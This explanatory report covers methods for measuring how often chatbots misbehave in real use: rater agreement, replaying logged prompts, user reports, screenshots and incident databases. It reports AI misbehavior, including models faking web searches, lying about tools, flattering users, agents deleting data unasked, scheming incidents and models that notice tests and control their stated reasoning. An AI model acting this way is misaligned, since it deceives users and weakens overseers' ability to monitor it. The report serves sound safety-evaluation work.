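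OpenAI had clinicians rate replies to users in distress as desirable or undesirable, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. They were judging the model's replies, not which users were ill, so their disagreement affects the estimated fall in bad replies but not the 0.07 percent figure.

Agreement of 71 to 77 percent is weaker than it sounds, because some of it would happen by chance. Researchers often adjust for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

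kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74 percent of replies. If each calls half the replies bad, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and kappa is 0.48. If each calls only 20 percent bad, they would agree on 68 percent by chance, and kappa is 0.19. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged 100 counseling dialogues. The model agreed with the experts 78 to 87 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.33 to 0.39.

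In the study by Jafari and colleagues, some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the group split almost evenly on how safe, empathetic and correct the replies were, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026).

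Other groups have reached much better agreement by asking narrower questions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used a rubric with items such as whether the chatbot confirmed that a user was having suicidal thoughts. Clinicians and a GPT-4o judge reached a reliability of 0.76, about the same as the clinicians alone. In 4.5 percent of comparisons, a clinician rated a reply's potential for harm as high and the judge did not. The reverse happened in 3.9 percent.

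*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also reports substantial agreement on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinicians helped write its criteria, but the raters were not specialists and the prompts were not from real users.

A detailed rubric makes ratings more consistent, but the choice of what goes into it can matter more than sampling error. Suppose two clinicians read the 1,000 flagged conversations from the earlier example. One uses a broad definition and counts 400 real cases, while the other uses a narrow definition and counts 200. The estimates for the flagged pile would be 8,000 and 4,000, both outside the interval of 5,400 to 6,600. The statistical corrections can't settle this disagreement, because they all treat the human labels as correct. An investigator could publish both estimates, along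 with the definition each clinician used.

### The first absolute rates

In July 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published the absolute rates missing from the October post. They measured how often two models' replies in real ChatGPT traffic broke the company's rules.

| Bad replies per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 |
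| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 |

The denominator is all replies, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm is based on about 26 cases in roughly 700,000 conversations, so its interval is 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0 falls within that interval, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

The rise in emotional reliance is too large for that. The model still might not be the cause, because Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during a single model's release than between successive models. Changes in users, system prompts or other settings could contribute.

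Another model, GPT-5, assigned the labels. OpenAI had validated it for this kind of work, but the researchers acknowledge that it may be imperfect, and a false-positive rate of 0.004 percent would produce all 26 self-harm cases. The figures cover only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before they reply, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, which people might prefer for sensitive subjects.

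These rates cannot reliably be combined with the October figures, because the two sets cover different models, periods and groups of users, and the category "mental health" may include more than psychosis and mania. About 10 in every 100,000 messages in the October figures showed possible psychosis or mania, and GPT-5.4 gave about 5 bad mental-health replies per 100,000, but this does not show that GPT-5.4 handled half of these conversations badly.

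OpenAI does not appear to have updated its estimates of the share of users in distress since October 2025. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a newer test, built with more than 80 mental-health experts, but test scores don't measure rates in real traffic. To show how often ChatGPT fails people in crisis, OpenAI would have to count both their conversations and the bad replies within them in the same sample.

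## Replaying logged prompts to measure a model's failure rate

Most of the estimates so far rely on the replies that people received at the time. In a *replay*, an investigator feeds logged prompts to a model version again and counts how often the behavior appears in the new replies. The investigator can then run the previous version on the same prompts to see how much of the problem the faulty update caused.

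### How a replay works

A replay has six steps:

1. Keep the withdrawn version, including its weights, system prompt, settings, filters and tools.
2. Draw a random sample of user messages from the exposure window.
3. Cut each conversation just after the sampled message, which removes the model's original reply and everything that followed.
4. Have the faulty version write a new reply, or several.
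5. Grade the new replies, using people, a classifier or both.
6. Weight the results to match real traffic.

As with logged replies, the overall failure rate is the sum of each source's rate weighted by its share of traffic. If the model answers 6 percent of the app's messages badly and 2 percent of the API's, and the app handled 90 percent of the traffic and the API the rest, the overall rate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2, or 5.6 percent.

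Extra replies to the same prompt are less useful than extra prompts. Twenty replies to each of 100 prompts make 2,000 replies. If every prompt has the same 5 percent chance of a wrong reply, these are as informative as single replies to 2,000 prompts, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 6 percent. If 5 of the 100 prompts always get a wrong reply and the others never do, the repeats add nothing to the estimate, and the interval is about 2 to 11 percent. Comparing the replies to each prompt shows which case is closer to the truth. If a few questions reliably trigger the fault, the developer can search the logs for other people who asked them.

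### Subtracting the baseline

Sound models give wrong answers too, so some of the people misled during an incident would have been misled anyway. To find the excess, the investigator runs both versions on the same prompts and counts the four possible results. Here are invented counts for 2,000 questions about the painkiller's dose, with one reply from each version:

| | Previous version wrong | Previous version right | Total |
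|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Faulty version right | 10 | 1,890 | 1,900 |
| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

The faulty version was wrong 5 percent of the time and the previous one 3 percent. Only the prompts where the versions disagree affect the difference. If *b* is the number that only the faulty version got wrong, *c* the number that only the previous version got wrong and *n* the number of prompts, then:

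excess = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The excess is 40 in 2,000, or 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 2.8. Across the week's 200,000 replies about the dose, that is 4,000 extra wrong replies, give or take 1,500. The other 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong replies would have occurred without the update.

If the investigator had used a separate sample of 2,000 prompts for each version, the interval would have been 0.8 to 3.2 points. Separate samples would need about 2.6 times as many prompts to give an interval as narrow as the paired one. Pairing helps here because both versions failed on 50 of the same prompts. When bad replies are rare and mostly due to chance, the versions seldom fail on the same prompt, so pairing helps little.

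A replay may also give rates that are too high or too low, because it rarely matches the original conditions exactly. If this mismatch multiplies both versions' rates by the same factor, it cancels out of their ratio but not their difference. Suppose readers find that 5 percent of the original replies were wrong, but a flawed replay gives only 4 percent for the faulty version and 2.4 percent for the previous one. The previous version's rate is 60 percent of the faulty one's, so the update caused about 40 percent of the original wrong replies, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting the replayed rates would underestimate this as 1.6 points.

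For this reason, before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared replays with each other by having both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answer logged GPT-5.5 conversations. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and bad mental-health replies fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI reported these as the only statistically significant changes in forbidden content, but it used a lenient threshold, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in each category, and did not correct for testing many categories at once.

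### When to replay and when to read the originals

If the original replies are still available, investigators should usually read them first. They are what people received, and the developer can use them to find and warn those who got a wrong dose. A replay can estimate how often the model goes wrong on such prompts, but it can't identify which users the model misled.

Replaying prompts can also miss a fault that lies outside the model. A replay on correctly configured servers would not have revealed Anthropic's routing error.

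Replay is most valuable when the original replies are gone. If the prompts are gone too, the investigator can use prompts from another period. For example, a developer that has lost the logs from a fault's first weeks could estimate the failure rate in those weeks by running the faulty version on recent prompts, provided that people were asking similar questions in both periods. Investigators can also run a classifier on the new replies if it was built after the originals were deleted.

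Replay can also isolate the cause of a failure. For example, an engineer could measure how much each of Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code contributed to the problems in the spring of 2026 by replaying the same sessions with each change switched on by itself, then in combination. Complaints alone could not show this. The same prompts can later test a proposed fix before it reaches users.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

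OpenAI has tested replay at scale under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had held with one ChatGPT model, removed a reply and had the next model write a new one, to predict how often the next model would misbehave after release. Incident replay uses the same estimator to measure past failures, by having the faulty version answer prompts from the period when it was in service.

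The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their predictions after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before its release, then improved their system and registered new ones on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21. The table shows five of the 20 categories, including some of the best and worst predictions.

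| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because some of these behaviors are more than a hundred times as common as others, even a method that only separated common behaviors from rare ones would get a high correlation.

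#### Comparison with simpler methods

One alternative method was OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases covered by both methods, a behavior's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult prompts predicted 7, about as many as random guessing would. In three of the six cases the difficult prompts got wrong, they showed no change because none of the models had misbehaved on any of the extremism prompts.

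The other baseline was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation's estimates were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. Its estimates were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs to know about these behaviors but can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

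Williams and colleagues also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. It now did better than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8. They say this comparison should no longer count as a confirmed prediction.

#### Calculator hacking

The study's best and worst results both involve *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had been looking for it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release and found the behavior, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the actual release. They call this limited evidence because it covers a single, fairly common behavior.

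For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 21 times as high. An investigator who underestimated by the same factor would report 1,000 affected replies when there had been 21,000.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own period of use. The model and the mix of prompts were the same, so any gap between the replay and the real rate had to come from the replay's conditions. Most of the largest errors came from those conditions. With perfect conditions, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed.

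This check is also the closest match to an incident replay, in which the faulty model answers its own users' prompts. OpenAI repeated it with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behavior. Some of the errors were small enough to be sampling noise, but several of those for dishonesty and similar behavior were not. An investigator with a similar system could reasonably expect to estimate the rates of most behaviors to within a factor of two. Before trusting the estimate for a particular fault, they should compare it with any surviving original replies.

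### Replaying agents

Agents are harder to replay because they edit files, run programs and use online services. Replaying a faulty agent on live systems could repeat the harm under investigation. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

The imitating model had the tool outputs from the original session, so it could return the same result for an identical command. It could also repeat a network failure, which matters because agents often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly breaks. For other commands, it could run code in a copy of the original files or look things up online without changing anything. OpenAI reports that with this setup, GPT-5.4's replayed sessions showed misbehavior at rates close to the real ones, though only just within the margin of error.

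The method also passed a test on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In replays of internal coding work, this model took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger paired comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks, and an automatic monitor raised 73 severe flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a drop of 53 percent. Treating the two sets of flags as independent gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 30 to 69 percent for that drop. The improvement is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain even with more than 50,000 tasks.

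*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) replays known incidents with current models instead of the ones that caused them. It covers five models in 108 re-created situations, most of them run three times per condition. Testing one model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a developer could afford to do it for every release. But three runs are too few to measure a rate. A model that caused harm in 40 percent of sessions would have a 22 percent chance of causing none in three runs.

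### What outsiders can do with public conversations

People outside a company rarely have its logs, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested this with WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. The researchers compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

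The WildChat estimates were typically within a factor of about 3 of the real rates, and 95 percent were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behavior that affects one reply in a thousand from one that affects one in a million, but not to detect a 50 percent increase. Replaying the WildChat prompts also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate. Williams and colleagues found that when the estimates were used to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

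WildChat is a poor substitute in two ways that matter for incidents. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations also had at most two user messages, so they would reveal little about a fault that grows over a long exchange, such as encouraging a delusion.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, but hiding it from the judge only raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviors from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

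Researchers can also use public prompts to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for anything it considered misaligned in the responses. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. GPT-5.4 might favor other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge produced almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out a shared bias.

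Outsiders can measure an incident this way only while the faulty version is still available. With the flattering GPT-4o update, they would have had about three days before the rollback began. A university could prepare by sending the same few thousand public prompts to the major models every day and saving the replies. It would then have a record from before, during and after a fault, even if nobody noticed the fault until later. The replies would come from the version the university could access, which may have a different system prompt and filters from the consumer app. Sheahan and Carroll avoided that problem because they could run OpenAI's full set of safeguards.

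### What a replay cannot re-create

A replay stops before the user can respond to the model's reply. In the original conversation, the user might have questioned the painkiller dose and got a correction. OpenAI replays only one reply at a time, and its early experiments with longer simulated conversations did not noticeably improve the estimates. Longer simulations may still improve estimates for a fault whose effects build up over several replies.

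Suppose, for example, that a user has already received ten flattering replies when the investigator cuts the conversation. The previous version may continue the flattery because of those replies. The investigator would then overestimate the previous version's flattery rate and underestimate how much the update increased it. To check for this, the investigator can also run both versions on conversations from before the update. Those have the opposite weakness, since they contain none of the earlier flattery that made the real conversations worse.

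Some of the original context also cannot be recovered. Web pages change, and a chatbot's memory of a user may have changed or disappeared since the incident. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files because their system could not process them. If the faulty model misread photographs of medicine labels, a replay that excluded attachments would miss the problem.

Developers also change their own systems, and a new system prompt, safety filter or sampling setting can alter the failure rate even if the weights are the same. OpenAI changed its simulation so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could no longer fairly check its published predictions for GPT-5.5. If a developer deletes the weights of a withdrawn model, nobody can replay prompts through it. Saving a complete copy of the faulty version and suspending the deletion of logs should therefore be among the first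 steps in an investigation.

Models may also behave differently if a conversation looks like a test, and OpenAI reports that this has influenced the results of some safety evaluations. Replays of real chats seem to look little like tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 identify which conversations were tests, it flagged 5.4 percent of real ones, 5.1 percent of replayed ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from each conventional evaluation.

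The results for agents are less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so the absence of a stated suspicion is now weaker evidence that the model had none. This matters most for deliberate misbehavior, such as evading a security control, since a model that gives the wrong dose because its information is wrong would probably do so in a test too.

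Finally, measuring rare behaviors requires replaying a very large number of messages. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, an investigator would need to replay about 20 million messages to find 100 cases. They could replay more of the conversations most likely to trigger the fault and weight the results, as with logged replies. If one harmful conversation is already known, they could also replay its last prompt thousands of times to see whether the model fails on it very rarely or nearly always. This would not show how many other people had sent a similar prompt.

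## What user reports, ratings and viral screenshots can and cannot show

Developers often learn of a fault because users complain, press a thumbs-down button or post a screenshot. Such reports arrive quickly, and people with no access to the logs can read many of them. But the number of reports depends on much more than how often the model misbehaved:

reports = (occurrences × chance of noticing × chance of reporting what one notices) + false reports

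False reports are complaints about events that never happened or that were not instances of the fault.

Suppose the painkiller fault had lasted two weeks and produced 10,000 wrong replies each week, and a newspaper had covered it at the start of the second week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that users notice | 2% | 3% |
| Share of those that users report | 10% | 20% |
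| True reports | 20 | 60 |
| False reports | 10 | 30 |
| All reports | 30 | 90 |

User reports can triple even when the model is no worse. Suppose a model gives 10,000 wrong replies in each of two weeks, and users report 30 of them in the first week and 90 in the second. An investigator who assumed that 30 reports always meant 10,000 wrong replies would estimate 30,000 for the second week. Even if engineers had halved the number of wrong replies that week, the same reporting rate would have produced 45 reports, more than in the first week.

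### A fault that users enjoyed

Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, most of its evidence about the update was favorable. OpenAI says its automated tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to four employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

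Some expert testers said the updated model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped cause the flattery. OpenAI had added them as a reward in training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A model trained on users' approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the A/B result was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

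User ratings are a reasonable signal of many faults, since someone whose code won't run may well press thumbs-down. They were the wrong signal here because people enjoy flattery. Someone told that a bad business idea is brilliant may press thumbs-up, and the more they believe it, the less reason they have to complain. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If an update pleased 10 percent of users and fed delusions in 0.1 percent, the average rating could still rise.

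OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Fortune (2025) reported that users then posted many examples of the model's behavior on social media. One person mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Complaints also exposed faults in Claude that Anthropic's internal tests had missed.

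The complaints about ChatGPT's flattery were accurate, but they were weak evidence of whom it harmed. People who posted examples had recognized the flattery, so they were probably not the ones it affected most. Some of the earliest signs came in March, in emails to OpenAI's leaders from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A search for complaints would have missed these emails because they praised ChatGPT.

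Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. An investigator who counted exposure only up to the rollback would miss any flattery the older version produced afterward.

### What ratings of Claude showed

Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings in all three types of distortion. The share was again above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that weren't really theirs. Low ratings were to be expected in those last two groups, because the classifier often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret.

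This shows that an investigator can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to find this kind of behavior. It doesn't prove that users prefer distorted answers, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

Ratings are also a risky way to track a behavior over time. Sharma and colleagues caution that the rise in disempowerment potential among rated conversations may partly reflect a change in who gives feedback. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, of which 5,000 are about broken code and 200 have disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the ratings about broken code to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 2 percent to 3.3 percent. Signs of vulnerability in users also became more common, perhaps because more vulnerable people had started giving feedback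 or because users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

### Lessons from drug side effects

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of side effects for decades. Researchers have measured how many cases those reports miss by looking intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then checking how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 of these studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. At 94 percent, each report represents about 17 cases, but across the middle half of the studies it could represent about 6 to 50.

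Serious cases often go unreported too. In the hospital studies of more serious side effects, the median share that went unreported was still 95 percent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4 percent of them were reported to the national reporting program.

News coverage can sharply increase the number of reports. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found an average of 6 reports a month before any press coverage and 79 a month while television news was covering the switch. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24.

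MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects begin to feel them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. So some of the extra reports may describe real suffering that the coverage helped cause. Similarly, a story about a chatbot's supposed consciousness might lead more people to seek conversations with it on that subject, which would increase occurrences as well as reports.

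#### Reporting ratios

Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare reports with other reports. The same method works for chatbots. Here are some invented complaints about the painkiller developer's models:

| | About drug doses | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Other versions | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

If *a* and *b* are the two kinds of complaint about the faulty version, and *c* and *d* are the same for the other versions, the *proportional reporting ratio* is:

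ratio = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Complaints about doses make up 6 percent of complaints about the faulty version and 1 percent of complaints about the others, so the ratio is 6. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common threshold for further investigation: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. A chi-square statistic that high means that chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference.

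The ratio has the advantage of staying the same if users complain twice as often about everything in a new version, but it does not show that the faulty version was six times as likely to give a wrong dose. A news story about wrong doses would raise the ratio, and many complaints about other problems would lower it. If the faulty version also flattered people and drew 1,000 complaints about that, doses would account for only 2 percent of its complaints, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 2.

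Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat these ratios as a first screen, after which experts have to read the individual reports. They criticize studies that use the ratios to calculate how common a side effect is or to claim that a drug caused it.

An AI developer can use the same screen but should not use the 94 percent figure, because doctors and pharmacists file many drug reports, while a chatbot's user may be the only person who saw the reply. If logs survive, the developer can measure its own reporting rate. The two pharmacists in the painkiller example found 100 wrong replies in a random sample. If the users who received 2 of those replies had complained, the reporting rate would be 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 7 percent. Each true report could represent from 14 to 400 wrong replies.

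### Checking and counting screenshots

People post screenshots because they are funny, alarming or embarrassing to a company, so ordinary failures rarely circulate. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is the largest attempt to count incidents from social media posts. The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained an image or a link to a shared conversation. They looked for AI systems that covertly pursued goals their users or developers did not intend, and for related behavior, such as an agent that deleted emails after its user told it to stop.

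| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap model screened them | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for credible evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. A slightly stricter threshold would have removed about three-quarters of them.

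Two experts also scored 52 of the posts. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with their consensus slightly more than they had agreed with each other. That supports the scoring but can't establish that the posts were genuine, because the experts and the model saw the same evidence and a well-made fake could fool them all.

A real screenshot can mislead too. It may leave out an earlier message in which the user told the chatbot to play a villain, or show a simple mistake that the user took for deceit. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to posts with unclear context or a more ordinary explanation, but they acknowledge some of the remaining reports may be inauthentic.

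A developer can check a screenshot more thoroughly:

1. Ask the person who posted it for the date, the product and a share link. The person can't edit the conversation behind the link, although they may still have coaxed the model.
2. With their permission, find the conversation in the logs, including any custom instructions and the system prompt.
3. If the record is gone, replay the conversation many times on the version that was in service.

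Failing to reproduce a reply shown in a screenshot does not prove that it was fake. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of its replies to a prompt, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 attempts will produce no misbehavior.

The investigator also has to distinguish copies of one event from similar events. A thousand reposts of one screenshot count as one occurrence, but ten people who received the same wrong dose count as ten, even if their screenshots look alike. Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that had similar enough text and described the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days, and they reviewed 14 viral incidents by hand. They acknowledge that this could leave some duplicates in and merge some separate incidents. For example, two programmers who lost files to the same agent in the same month might count as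 one incident.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 during the study, a factor of 4.9. To allow for growing attention, the researchers compared this with the number of posts that passed the first screen, which rose by a factor of 1.7. Incidents therefore became about 2.9 times as common among those posts. But several new AI agents came out in those months, and a threefold increase in the use of agents could alone explain the difference. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. The researchers had no count of how often people used these systems, so they could not tell whether the systems had become more likely to misbehave.

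### Incident databases

Most entries in the public databases that researchers often use to study AI incidents begin as news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known databases. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. At the time of the paper, this database had 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of submissions. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to process news automatically, had 9,218 incidents. It groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story published a week later can become a separate incident.

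Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for that year, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these instances came from two entries about broad patterns, one of which was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

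A database can also record many cases as one. The OECD monitor recorded press coverage of a study of nearly 700 cases by Shaffer Shane and colleagues as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026). But one product can account for many entries, so *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyzed 1,331 incidents involving children, warns against reading its counts as numbers of distinct failures.

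Changes in attention make trends in incident counts hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI increases the number of recorded incidents, which can create a false link between incidents and growing use. As AI becomes routine, journalists may cover each incident less, which would bias the count downward. Counting articles doesn't correct for these changes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the number of articles attached to an entry in the AI Incident Database doesn't reliably measure the incident's press coverage.

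Even when incidents are counted accurately, their number can rise while the failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which chatbots handled suicide or self-harm badly rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly would have fallen from 60 to 33 percent. Those percentages are probably far too high, because they are based on OpenAI's results from deliberately difficult test conversations, but the example shows why incident counts should be compared with the total number of conversations on the subject.

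### How to use reports

User reports are best for detecting a fault. One verified screenshot is enough to start an investigation, and a sudden change in what people complain about is a good reason to test for a new problem. Developers should look for unusual praise as well as complaints, since OpenAI's leaders received such praise by email a month before the April update.

User reports and screenshots can help date a fault, because it must have begun by the time of the earliest verified example. Verified examples from after a rollback suggest that some users still had the faulty version or that the older version had the same problem.

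User reports can help investigators decide which users to study first. If 24 of 30 complaints about wrong doses came from people who had photographed a medicine label, the investigator should take a separate sample of conversations that include photographs. The investigator should estimate the failure rate from that sample, not from the complaints, because people with photographs might have found the mistake easier to notice.

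The number of verified, distinct cases is a lower bound on how many occurred. If the investigator confirms 40 of the 90 complaints from the second week, at least 40 wrong replies occurred that week. With two separate lists, the investigator can sometimes use capture–recapture methods to estimate from their overlap how many cases appear on neither list.

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to the hospital and three of whom died. That is a minimum for the number of such crises, but it does not establish that ChatGPT caused each one. Dividing 50 by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would give a rate of 1 in 16 million, which would mostly reflect how many cases the reporters could find.

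## Counting from outside: the Grok image estimates of January 2026

Chatbot conversations are private, so people outside a company usually have to rely on complaints and screenshots. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a partial exception. When users ask its account on the social network X for a picture, it posts the result publicly. Researchers can collect those posts without the developer's logs or user complaints.

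In late December 2025, shortly after Musk announced that X users could edit any posted photo with one click, large numbers of people began asking Grok to undress others in pictures. Most of the targets were women and some were children. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 8 or 9 (accounts differ) and tightened the rules again a few days later. By January 22, researchers and journalists had published several estimates of how many sexualized images Grok had posted, the best known being 3 million in 11 days.

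### How to count a public feed

An outside count takes six steps:

1. Establish how many images the account posted in the period.
2. Draw a random sample of them.
3. Define the category.
4. Label the sample, usually with an AI model.
5. Have people check some of the labels.
6. Multiply the total by the share of the sample in the category.

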